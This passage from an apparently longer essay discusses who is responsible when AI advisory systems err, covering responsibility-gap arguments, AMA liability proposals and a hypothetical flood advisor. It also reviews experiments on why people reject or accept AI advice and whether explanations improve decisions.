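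Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and to submit the justification and evidence to public review before it starts using the algorithm. He does not conclude that governments should remove the official and let the algorithm decide. To test its oversight, the flood authority could, for example, run drills with errors planted in some of the advisor's recommendations. If officials missed most of the errors, the authority could no longer count their approval as a safeguard.

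If responsibility depended only on knowledge, however, a developer that never tested its advisor with out-of-date information could escape blame because it knew less about the danger. Responsibility therefore has to depend also on what each party could reasonably have found out.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in a 2004 paper about machines that learn.

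1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict how it will behave.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. If it works as the manual describes, the operator is responsible for how they use it, and if it does not, the manufacturer is.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules by which it acts, so that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict everything it will do.
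4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions.
5. It would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

Matthias thought that society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility do not cover them. Many of today's AI advisors do not learn while in use, because the developer fixes the model before release. The third step of his argument can still hold for these systems, because the developer chooses the training data and method but does not write the rules the model ends up with and cannot predict its response to every new situation.

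Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about weapons in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*. He starts from a requirement of just war theory that somebody must be responsible for deaths in war. He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and asks whom a court could try for the crime.

Sparrow considers who is responsible when an autonomous military aircraft attacks the wrong target. He argues that the programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that this might happen. They also designed the aircraft to make choices they could not foresee, so he compares them to parents, who do not answer for everything their grown children do. The officer who sent the aircraft on its mission did not choose the target, and the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less her orders determine what it attacks. Sparrow thinks the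 aircraft cannot be responsible either, because it would have to be punishable, and punishment requires something that can suffer. He concludes that it is wrong to use such weapons, since nobody could justly answer for what they do.

An advised decision differs from Sparrow's case because a person approves each action. His argument would extend to the flood official only if her approval gave her little real control. That would be plausible if she had to respond within a minute and could see only the word "evacuate", but much less plausible if she had an hour, a telephone and a list of the roads the advisor had treated as open. The responsibility gap therefore depends partly on how the deployer sets up her work.

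### Three replies

Both arguments rest on the doubtful inference that if nobody could have predicted a particular error, nobody is responsible for it. A man who lets an aggressive dog run loose in a park cannot predict whom it will bite, but people would rightly blame him for the bite because he knew the kind of risk he was taking. Likewise, a developer may know that its advisor sometimes gets evacuations wrong without being able to predict which ones. Anyone who released or bought the advisor without good reason to think the risk acceptable would be reckless or negligent, and people have long blamed each other for that.

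Daniel Tigard defended a broader version of this reply in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He thinks that holding people responsible includes several practices, such as demanding their reasons, judging their character and imposing sanctions. Even if sanctions seem unfair after an accident, demanding reasons can still make sense. For example, investigators who don't want to punish anyone could ask the developer why it released the advisor.

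This reply does not cover every case. Suppose the developer tested the advisor thoroughly, the authority had good reason to buy it, the official made every sensible check, and the advice was still fatally wrong. Nobody took an unreasonable risk, so nobody deserves blame. The same can be true when a well-tested drug has a rare and deadly side effect. People regard such a death as a misfortune for which the family may deserve compensation, and it isn't obvious that an AI system's error should trouble them more. Sparrow could answer that killing in war is different, because combatants owe it to the people they attack to ensure that someone takes responsibility for the killing.

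An organisation may also deserve blame when no individual does. The philosopher Philip Pettit illustrates this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the courts did not find any individual's faults serious enough to match the disaster. Pettit argues that a company can itself be a fitting target of blame because it can form judgements about what it ought to do and change its procedures in response to criticism. A flood authority can do the same. But its managers may prefer to let the organisation apologise to avoid explaining their own decisions. An inquiry should therefore look for individual faults before it blames the organisation.

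Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a high-ranking officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, including actions nobody can foresee, as a condition of using it. The agreement would give the officer a strong reason to refuse a weapon that the army had not tested properly. Victims would also know from the start whom they could hold to account.

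But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone blameworthy. A man who agrees to serve another person's prison sentence does not become guilty of the crime. A person can, however, agree to take on duties, such as explaining what happened, apologising, paying compensation and preventing a recurrence. Whether the agreement is fair depends on who makes it. The head of the flood authority could refuse to buy the advisor or insist on changes. If the authority instead required every junior official to accept responsibility for the advisor's errors at the start of a shift, it would create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

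### Whether the advisor could answer for itself

An AI advisor can already produce an apology, and a future one might understand what it had done. Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial agent can be the source of a moral wrong even if it has no feelings or intentions, and that people can respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. They call such an agent accountable but think responsibility requires more.

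An inquiry might well recommend modifying or deleting the flood advisor, which could prevent further deaths. But these measures work like replacing a faulty valve. They would be sanctions only if the advisor cared about avoiding them, or at least adjusted its behaviour because it expected them. Current systems can respond to a threat in a prompt, but that doesn't show they have anything to lose. An advisor that cannot face consequences would therefore not be accountable in Bovens's sense, even if it could explain itself.

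A fine would have the same problem. A legislature could let an AI system hold money or require insurance for it, and victims could then claim compensation from the fund. But someone else would have paid the premiums, and only those payments would give anyone a reason to be careful. If victims could claim no more than the fund held, the developer could protect itself from larger claims by giving the system a small fund. Companies limit their owners' losses in a similar way, but they have directors who can lose their jobs and be questioned by an inquiry.

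Holding an AI system responsible for its recommendations would be harmful if it made people less accountable. If AI systems someday have interests that a penalty could affect, it might make sense to hold them responsible alongside their developers and deployers, but that would not excuse the people who chose to rely on them.

### One error and four contributors

An invented example of a single error makes the disagreement easier to judge. At two o'clock, the advisor recommends that the official evacuate the town over the bridge. A road crew closed the bridge at one, but the highway authority's list of closures does not show this because nobody has updated it since noon. The advisor treats any road not on the list as open. The official, who has not heard about the closure, gives the order. Cars queue at the barrier, the river rises and eleven people drown.

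| Contributor | What it knew | What it could have checked | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | In an earlier trial, closures reached such lists up to two hours late | How the advisor behaves when the list is out of date | The screen, so that it showed the age of the list |
| Flood authority, which bought the advisor | The manual mentioned the delay | Whether officials notice a closed road during a drill | Its procedure, so that someone had to call the road crews |
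| Highway authority, which owned the data | Nobody was updating the list, but not that an evacuation advisor used it | Who relied on the list | Its staffing, or a warning on the list |
| Official | The recommended route, but not the age of the data | The state of the bridge, with a ten-minute call | Her own order |

The developer and the flood authority are most to blame. Both knew that data on road closures could arrive late, and either could have prevented the deaths cheaply, long before the flood. The highway authority neglected a duty, but it had less reason to expect that people would drown as a result. It would be more to blame if it had signed an agreement to supply data for evacuations.

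The official could have called the road crew. Whether she should have depends on what else she had to do in that hour and whether she had any reason to doubt the route. If the authority had trained her to trust the route, and she spent the time arranging ambulances for the hospital, she deserves little blame. She would deserve much more if the road crew had phoned her about the closure and she had sent people to the bridge anyway, because she would have had a crucial fact that the advisor lacked.

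Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, would first ask whether the data or the system was at fault. He holds the people who maintain the data accountable if the data were wrong, and those who designed, tested and authorised the system accountable if it behaved in a way its designers did not anticipate. In his view, the data failed if a person using the same information would have made the same mistake. His medical example is a sepsis prediction tool that missed about two-thirds of cases at one American hospital system. He attributes the missed cases to incomplete and inconsistent patient records.

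His distinction would point to the highway authority, since its list was wrong. However, an official who had opened the list herself might have seen "last updated 12:00" at the top and called the road crew. The advisor passed on the list's contents without the date. The stale list became deadly because the design hid its age, so the fault lay in both the data and the system. The same may be true of the sepsis tool, because hospital records are often incomplete and a developer should expect that.

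Any one of the four could have prevented the deaths, so their shares of blame do not have to add up to a fixed total. Finding that the developer was badly at fault does not make the flood authority's failure to hold a drill any less serious. Compensation is different, because the families should receive it only once and its cost has to be divided. People who treat responsibility like compensation may think they have to accuse the developer to defend the official, or the reverse.

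The case also leaves no responsibility gap, even though the official could not have explained the advisor's recommendation. A gap could arise if the closure had been on the list and the advisor had still sent people to the bridge, for reasons nobody could reconstruct, after avoiding closed roads in thousands of realistic tests. The developer and the authority might then have been right to think the risk acceptable, but they would still have to explain why they thought so and find out whether the error could happen again.

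### How American doctors want to divide responsibility

On 13 October 2026, the American Medical Association, the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, published a non-binding governance framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions, which divides responsibility in a similar way. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it says healthcare providers should assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm. They should also define what the AI may do and how much human or institutional oversight it needs.

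At the end of the month the AMA added a liability framework that gives separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). This is close to Elish's complaint, although the framework still gives doctors some responsibility.

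Bruce (2026) notes in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also criticises indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. These clauses make one party cover the other's losses, so a vendor can use them to pass the cost of its product's errors to its customers. An opinion article on KevinMD (2026), a website for doctors, objects to terms that put all the risk from a model's mistakes on the clinician's licence. A contract can thus assign responsibility for errors to people who do not control the product, before any patient is treated.

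In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to shield doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). Hospitals, insurers and others that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for resulting harmful errors, and AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation that rests on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the doctor may be unable to verify. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the policy would also protect doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation.

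The main objection to shielding doctors from liability is that it would make them less careful. A doctor who may have to pay for a mistake has a reason to check a recommendation, and she is often the only person who both knows the patient and can stop the treatment. The objection is stronger if the law protects her both when she follows the advice and when she rejects it, because the prospect of a lawsuit would then give her no reason to think carefully about which to do.

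Research on ordinary medical care suggests that the threat of lawsuits might have only a small effect on how careful doctors are. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where patients on active duty could not sue for malpractice but other patients could. In 2019 they reported that doctors spent about 5% less on inpatient care for patients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to those patients' health. Doctors also have other reasons to be careful, including concern for their patients and the risk of losing their licence. But Frakes and Gruber did not study AI advice, and doctors may be more tempted to skip the tedious work of checking a recommendation that is nearly always right.

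How well a liability shield protects doctors who use a product "as intended" depends on what intended use includes. If it includes comparing the recommendation with what the doctor already knows about the patient, the shield would cover errors she could not have detected and leave her liable for those she should have noticed. That would match responsibility to control and knowledge. But vendors help define intended use, and a vendor could make the shield worthless by telling doctors to verify every output independently, which no doctor with a full clinic could do. The law would have to limit the required checks to those that doctors can make in practice.

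The AMA also has an interest in the outcome, since its members would benefit from the shield. It told the White House that fear of liability makes doctors hesitate to adopt AI, and it may be partly right. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who reject AI advice may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Other groups also prefer arrangements that suit their members. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, while the trade association for device makers opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

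Shielding doctors from lawsuits could hurt patients even if doctors remained just as careful. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted in Medical Brief, warns that patients may struggle to learn how an AI product works, to propose a reasonable alternative design or to prove that the product caused their injury. The companies and doctors involved may also blame one another. A patient who lost the right to sue her doctor would have to bring a harder case against a vendor. The shield would be fair to her only if the same law made that case easier, for instance by requiring the vendor to hand over its test results and the record of its product's recommendations.

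## Why decision-makers turn down good recommendations

The flood official can also go wrong by ignoring the advisor. If it correctly recommends evacuation and she keeps everyone at home, the town floods with its residents still there. People may reject good advice because nobody has explained the reasons for it, but they also reject it for other reasons, such as remembering an earlier mistake or fearing that they will have to defend a decision made on a machine's word. Designers of advisory systems have long assumed that people reject good advice mainly for lack of an explanation, and that better explanations would solve the problem, but experiments give this idea only limited support.

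### What doctors wanted from expert systems

The assumption is at least as old as expert systems, programs that gave advice by applying rules that specialists had supplied. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, asked 146 doctors what such a program should be able to do. Eighty-five had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or doctors practising nearby. All 146 rated 15 possible demands from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

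The doctors rated a program's ability to explain its decisions highest, with an average of 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis second to last, at −0.45. They were apparently willing to accept a program that was sometimes wrong, as a human consultant is, but they wanted it to explain its reasoning. Those who took the course about the technology and answered again afterwards asked for more from the programs than they had before.

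Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a system that "dogmatically offers advice", even if it was impressively accurate. That prediction goes further than their evidence, because their survey recorded what doctors said they wanted, and none of the doctors had to decide whether to follow a recommendation about a patient. Someone who sincerely asks for explanations can still follow advice that comes without one, or reject advice after reading the explanation. The doctors also thought it slightly more likely than not that patients would blame the program for errors in their care.

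### Mistakes that people have seen

According to *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. This is the best-known finding on algorithm aversion. It is reasonable to trust an advisor less after a mistake, but it is wrong to count the machine's mistakes without counting one's own. If the flood official remembers that the advisor's recommendation led to an unnecessary evacuation last spring, she should also remember how often officials ordered unnecessary evacuations before they had the advisor.

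Explaining last spring's error might help more than explaining today's recommendation, which would not change what happened then. If the developer traced the error to a broken gauge and replaced the gauge, the official would have a good reason to give that error less weight.

Dietvorst's team later found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its predictions, even slightly. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated that experiment with a different task and added explanations. They asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour, using the weather and the time of day. Participants knew that the model's predictions were off by 80 bicycles on average, when average demand was 190. One group had to choose between using the model's predictions unchanged and ignoring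 the model. A second group could ignore the model or use its predictions and adjust each one by up to 50 bicycles. A third group saw every prediction and could change it as much as they liked. About half of the participants also saw graphs of how each factor contributed to the model's predictions.

People were significantly more willing to use the model when they could adjust its predictions by 50 bicycles. The graphs made them only slightly more willing, a difference that was not statistically significant. A larger experiment might find that graphs help a little, but this one gives little reason to think that seeing how a model works can replace some control over the result. The control was also useful to some people. Of the 68 participants who predicted more accurately than the model, 67 had access to its predictions and could presumably correct some of its errors.

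An official could adjust a recommendation to evacuate, even though it isn't a number, by sending the hospital's patients first or beginning with the streets nearest the river. She might resist the advice less if it offered such stages rather than only "evacuate" or "stay". Her changes may not improve the plan, since delaying one part could block the roads for the rest.

Other experiments have found the opposite of aversion, which researchers call algorithm appreciation. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), Jennifer Logg and colleagues showed in 2019 that people are more likely to follow identical advice if it comes from an algorithm than from a person, even when they have little or no idea how the algorithm works. This finding is strong evidence that a missing explanation does not by itself make people reject advice.

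The two findings are compatible if people begin with high expectations of algorithms and lose confidence when they see one fail. Expertise also seems to matter, because aversion is often stronger among experts in the subject, and doctors, officials and commanders are experts in their fields. They may overrate their own judgement, but they are also more likely than the public to know something that the algorithm does not account for, so some of their resistance may be justified.

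### Advice that looks wrong

An advisor is most useful when it recommends something the decision-maker would not have done anyway, but such advice is also easy to mistake for an error. In *Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence*, Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues studied this problem with an experiment about an online rental market. They compared recommendations that participants would see as an unexpected loss with recommendations presented as a gain, and varied whether the advisor was a person or an AI system.

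Participants followed advice significantly less often when it looked like an unexpected loss. The drop was smaller when the advice came from an AI system, the opposite of what one would expect from algorithm aversion. Seeking an explanation had only a limited effect on whether participants followed the advice, even after accounting for who gave it.

Ordering eight thousand people to leave on a dry afternoon is also unexpected and certain to be costly. The result suggests that the official might resist such advice from a hydrologist at least as strongly as from a machine. An explanation might still persuade her. If she learned that the reservoir upstream had begun to overflow and that the water would take five hours to reach the town, the normal reading at the bridge would no longer count against the advice. A statement that "several risk factors are elevated" would not explain why the reading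 was normal. An experiment on rentals cannot show how often real explanations supply the missing fact.

Perhaps people reject advice when they disagree with the reasons behind it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with a recommendation from agreement with its reasons. Their 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three chatbots. One dilemma was whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for a work presentation.

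For someone who valued caring for others more than achievement, the replies to that dilemma were as follows.

| Recommendation | Reason given | Match with the participant's values |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about your friend | Decision and reason |
| Go to the party | It shows competence and strengthens your reputation | Decision only |
| Stay at home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | Reason only |

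Participants said which chatbot they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the one that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that matched both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so among the chatbots that agreed with their decision, participants showed no clear preference for the one that also shared their reasons. Park and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to hear a case for the alternative based on what they cared about.

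These were choices about whom to consult. Nobody had to follow the advice, the dilemmas had no correct answer, and the team inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire. An official with an hour to act may have less interest in hearing the other side. When participants later considered new tasks, they no longer preferred the chatbot that shared only their reasons. They refused all three chatbots in 12% of choices about consulting one and in 38% of choices about letting one act for them on the same tasks. That fits the bicycle experiment, in which people also seemed to care about keeping control.

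### The blame for trusting a machine

An official may believe that a recommendation is probably right and still reject it, because she expects more blame for an error made on a machine's word than for an error of her own. Suppose that when she and the advisor disagree, the advisor is right 70% of the time. Assume too that there are only two options, so that one of them must be right, and that the two possible errors are equally grave. Let M be the blame she would receive for wrongly following the machine, and H the blame for wrongly trusting her own judgement. Then

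expected blame if she follows = 0.30 × M

expected blame if she overrides = 0.70 × H.

She does better by rejecting the advice if 0.30M is greater than 0.70H, which means M must be more than about 2.3 times H. If H is 10 and M is 30, for example, her average penalty is 9 if she follows the advice and 7 if she overrides it. She protects herself by overriding, although this raises the chance of a wrong decision from 30% to 70%.

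Overriding the advice is less attractive when the advisor is more accurate. If the advisor were right in 90% of disagreements, M would have to be more than nine times H for overriding to carry less expected blame. Suppose the official also minds the harm itself as much as 20 units of blame, whoever's idea the decision was. The totals become 0.30 × (30 + 20) = 15 for following and 0.70 × (10 + 20) = 21 for overriding, so she follows the advice. The calculation describes a pressure on decision-makers, which they may resist.

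An explanation can change this calculation if she can repeat it to other people. At an inquiry, "The reservoir was overflowing and we had five hours" is a much better answer than "The computer told me to", even if she learned both facts from the computer. If the explanation halves M to 15, her expected blame for following the recommendation is only 4.5, and she no longer has a selfish reason to override it. The explanation may also raise H, because rejecting a clear written warning is harder for an official to defend than ignoring an unexplained alert.

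However, an explanation can have these effects without being true. A convincing but invented rationale would also lower M, at least until somebody checked it, and would make the decision-maker more willing to follow both right and wrong advice. Explanations may therefore make advice easier to defend without helping people tell whether it is right.

It is unrealistic to assume that both errors are equally serious in a flood. Suppose instead that the official would receive 100 units of blame for leaving people to drown and 10 for a needless evacuation, and that either figure doubles if the official was following the AI advisor's recommendation. The advisor is still right in 70% of the cases where it and the official disagree.

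| The disagreement | Expected blame if she follows | Expected blame if she overrides | What protects her |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Advisor recommends evacuating, she would stay | 0.30 × 20 = 6 | 0.70 × 100 = 70 | Evacuating |
| Advisor recommends staying, she would evacuate | 0.30 × 200 = 60 | 0.70 × 10 = 7 | Evacuating |

She would evacuate in both cases, so the advisor would not change her decision. Here, fear of blame leads her to reject good advice only when the advice is to choose the option that is harder to defend afterwards.

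People may judge themselves more harshly for relying on a machine. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) found that relying on AI led to stronger regret than relying on human advice, and that people felt more regret when they had gone against the norm. This does not show that M is greater than H, because the study measured regret rather than blame from an inquiry, and compared AI advice with human advice. But it suggests that the official would find the advisor easier to follow if her colleagues routinely followed it. Doctors may even face the opposite pressure from the one in the first sum, if those who reject AI advice are more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

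### Judges with a recommendation to point to

Bail decisions offer a test because the public can see one kind of error much more easily than the other. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face a scandal. If she keeps a harmless person in jail, nobody can ever show that he would have behaved well. A judge who wants to avoid blame is therefore likely to be too strict. A recommendation to be lenient should make her less strict, because she can cite it if the release goes badly.

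In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 cases in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. A checklist added up points for facts such as earlier failures to appear in court, and officers could tell the judge by telephone whether the defendant was low, moderate or high risk. From June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

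The law did not change how risk was calculated, so the recommendation gave no new information about the defendant to a judge who already knew the risk level. Any effect on such a judge must have come from something other than new information. After the law took effect, lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50%. Part of that increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, because the law also required judges to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she estimated that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

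She then looked at people accused of minor offences who had none of the checklist's risk factors. A judge could learn hardly anything new about them from a risk score, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright thinks the recommendation made mistakes less harmful to judges, because some of the blame would go to whoever had designed it. The results fit this explanation, but she did not measure what judges feared or why they changed their decisions. They may instead have thought they ought to follow the legislature's recommendation, or preferred not to give a reason for overriding it. The effect may be smaller when the recommendation comes from a company's AI system without a law behind it.

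If she is right, following the recommendation reduced the blame for an error, so M was smaller than H. For this, the judges needed a recommendation from a body whose authority other people accepted, not a new explanation of the risk score. The same wish to avoid blame can therefore lead one decision-maker to reject good advice and another to accept it, depending on who endorses it.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct changed little. A change in the judges' incentives is the more likely cause, since an approaching election does not make an algorithm more accurate. But detention was also the politically safer choice, so the finding does not show that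 judges under scrutiny would be equally willing to follow a recommendation to release someone.

### Lenders who preferred not to know

If explanations protected decision-makers from blame, people should want to see them. Chan tested this in *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026) by asking participants to act as loan officers for a private American lender. They decided how to allocate real $10,000 loans between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI system had rated as high risk. His pre-registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), planned for 2,500 participants.

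Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see borrowers' risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them. Participants who earned a bonus if borrowers repaid were more likely than others to ask for the scores and less likely to ask for the explanation. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely than others to avoid the explanation. This difference almost vanished when the experimenters replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details. These participants seem to have wanted to avoid learning that they could earn their bonus by acting on a biased prediction, rather than to have disliked explanations in general.

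Choosing not to know may protect people's self-image better than it protects them from punishment by others. *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of Chan's paper on the website Altiorem, reports that other participants punished loan officers who had accepted biased recommendations, and imposed higher penalties on those who had chosen not to find out whether they were biased. According to the summary, the repayment bonus was one dollar, so even a small sum was enough to affect what people wanted to know. A professional who could lose her licence might behave more carefully.

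When explanations revealed that the AI had penalised women or people who were not white, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that was most profitable for the lender. An explanation can therefore lead people to reject advice, and sometimes it should. Here, the discrimination gave participants a moral reason to refuse. A deployer that measures success by how often staff accept the AI's advice would count their refusal as a failure.

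Chan also found that, apart from conscience, people may ignore explanations because they fail to see how useful they are. In a separate experiment, an AI had rated a borrower as high risk, perhaps because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation of whether the gap had caused the rating. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the rating, the rating was probably mistaken. But participants offered 25.6% less for it than before. After the experimenters explained this reasoning, their offers rose by 23.7%.

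The flood official who knows about the closed bridge is in much the same position. Because she knows about the closure, she has more reason to check whether the advisor treated the bridge as open. But if she reasons like Chan's participants, she might think her knowledge makes the explanation unnecessary, and a "show explanation" button would be of little use. The advisor could instead display the roads it assumed were open and ask whether she knows of any that are closed.

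Some people also turn to AI because they would rather not make the decision themselves. In *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025), 810 participants tried to distinguish facts about food from myths. Those with a stronger tendency to leave decisions to others were more likely to seek the AI's information and reported relying on it more, but they spent less time reading its explanations. Nobody was going to question them about their answers, so they did not need reasons they could repeat. An official who expects an inquiry has more reason to read the explanation, but she may still prefer a recommendation she can cite to an explanation that makes her reconsider.

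### Which causes an explanation could remove

If the flood official turns down good advice, the remedy depends on her reason for doing so.

| Why she rejects good advice | What an explanation could do | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| She cannot tell whether the advisor knows what she knows | Remove the doubt, if it lists the facts used | A quick way to add a missing fact |
| The advice contradicts what she can see | Resolve the contradiction, if it contains the fact that she lacks | A call to someone who can confirm that fact |
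| She fears blame for trusting a machine | Reduce the fear, if she can repeat it to an inquiry | A rule that says when she may rely on the advisor |
| She remembers an earlier error | Little, unless it also accounts for that error | A comparison with officials' own record |
| She wants some control over the result | Little | Options that she can adjust |
| She would rather not know the grounds | Nothing, if she does not read it | Showing the important facts by default |
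| She would be blamed far more for one kind of error than for the other | Little, if the difference is large | A forum that judges both kinds of error fairly |

A rule about when to rely on the advisor could work even if nobody could explain a particular recommendation. The flood authority might announce before the season starts that an official who has checked the roads and called the dam may follow the advisor, and that the authority will defend her if the advice is wrong. That would reduce M directly, much as the Kentucky law may have done for judges. It would also protect her when she followed bad advice, so the authority should make the promise only if it has good evidence that the advisor is right more often than its officials are.

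## Do explanations lead to better decisions?

The flood authority can't judge its explanations by whether officials accept more of the advisor's recommendations, because they may be accepting more bad recommendations as well as more good ones. It needs to know whether officials make better decisions with the explanations, and experiments on that question have had mixed results.

### More acceptance, fewer errors caught

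In an invented example, an advisor makes 100 recommendations, each a choice between two options, and 90 are right. Without explanations, an official accepts 85% of the right recommendations and rejects 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 95% of the right ones but rejects only 20% of the wrong ones.

| Out of 100 decisions | Without explanations | With explanations | If she always followed |
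|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right advice accepted | 76.5 | 85.5 | 90 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Correct decisions** | **80.5** | **87.5** | **90** |
| Right advice rejected | 13.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The explanations make her more accurate, but she catches half as many of the advisor's errors as before. She would be even more accurate if she approved every recommendation without thinking about it. If the authority employs her to catch the advisor's mistakes, the explanations have made her worse at that job, even though the authority's accuracy figures improved.

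Whether this trade is worth making depends on how good the advisor is. Let p be the share of recommendations that are right, a the share of right ones she accepts, and r the share of wrong ones she rejects. Then

accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · r.

The explanations add 0.10 to a and take 0.20 from r, so they improve her accuracy only if 0.10p is greater than 0.20(1 − p), that is, if p is above two-thirds. If the advisor were right 60% of the time, the same change in her behaviour would lower her accuracy from 67% to 65%. Experimenters usually choose how often the AI in their study is right, so whether they find that explanations raise or lower accuracy depends partly on that choice.

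The harm done by each kind of error also matters. In the table, explanations prevent nine rejections of good advice and cause two acceptances of bad advice. If following bad advice does more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting good advice, the official with explanations does more harm overall, even though she is right more often.

An official makes better decisions than the AI advisor would alone only if she rejects more bad recommendations than good ones. Suppose 90 of every 100 recommendations are good. If she accepts 95% of those, she rejects 4.5 good recommendations, so she would need to reject more than 45% of the 10 bad ones.

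### Experiments with earlier systems

Researchers used to test explanations by asking people to predict what an AI would answer, or to say how much they trusted it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared such tests with real decisions about photographs of food. Neither the results of the prediction task nor people's trust and preferences predicted how well they would decide. The flood authority would therefore learn little about the quality of officials' decisions by asking them whether they liked the explanations.

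In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive and to answer questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that each could plausibly correct the other. People did better with the AI than without it. Adding explanations did not improve their performance further, but it made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

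In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. An ordinary AI model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it came with heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced it. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The biased model's heat maps highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, which should have revealed the bias.

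A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference on average, though explanations could still have helped a great deal in some cases. Most of these systems explained their recommendations by highlighting words or parts of an image, whereas a language model can now write a paragraph in favour of any recommendation.

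### Written rationales and rejected ideas

MIT Solve, a platform that funds projects with a social purpose, receives far more proposals than it can examine closely. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) used its 2024 health equity competition to test written rationales on real work. They recruited 72 experts and 156 other volunteers to decide whether each of 48 proposals was good enough for the next round. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, and others saw both the recommendation and a rationale for it.

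Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. Seeing a rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended failure on an objective criterion, such as whether the application was complete. On subjective criteria, evaluators who saw a rationale were 12 percentage points more likely to follow the recommendation than those who saw only the verdict. Experts were as susceptible as non-experts.

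The first analysis showed that rationales changed decisions. To test whether they also improved them, the team compared the evaluators' decisions with those of an independent panel of experts. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that bare recommendations brought evaluators closer to the panel's view, while recommendations with a rationale did not. Evaluators who read rationales were especially likely to follow advice to reject, and they turned down substantially more proposals that the panel would have advanced. They also made fewer "productive overrides", the researchers' term for correctly going against the AI.

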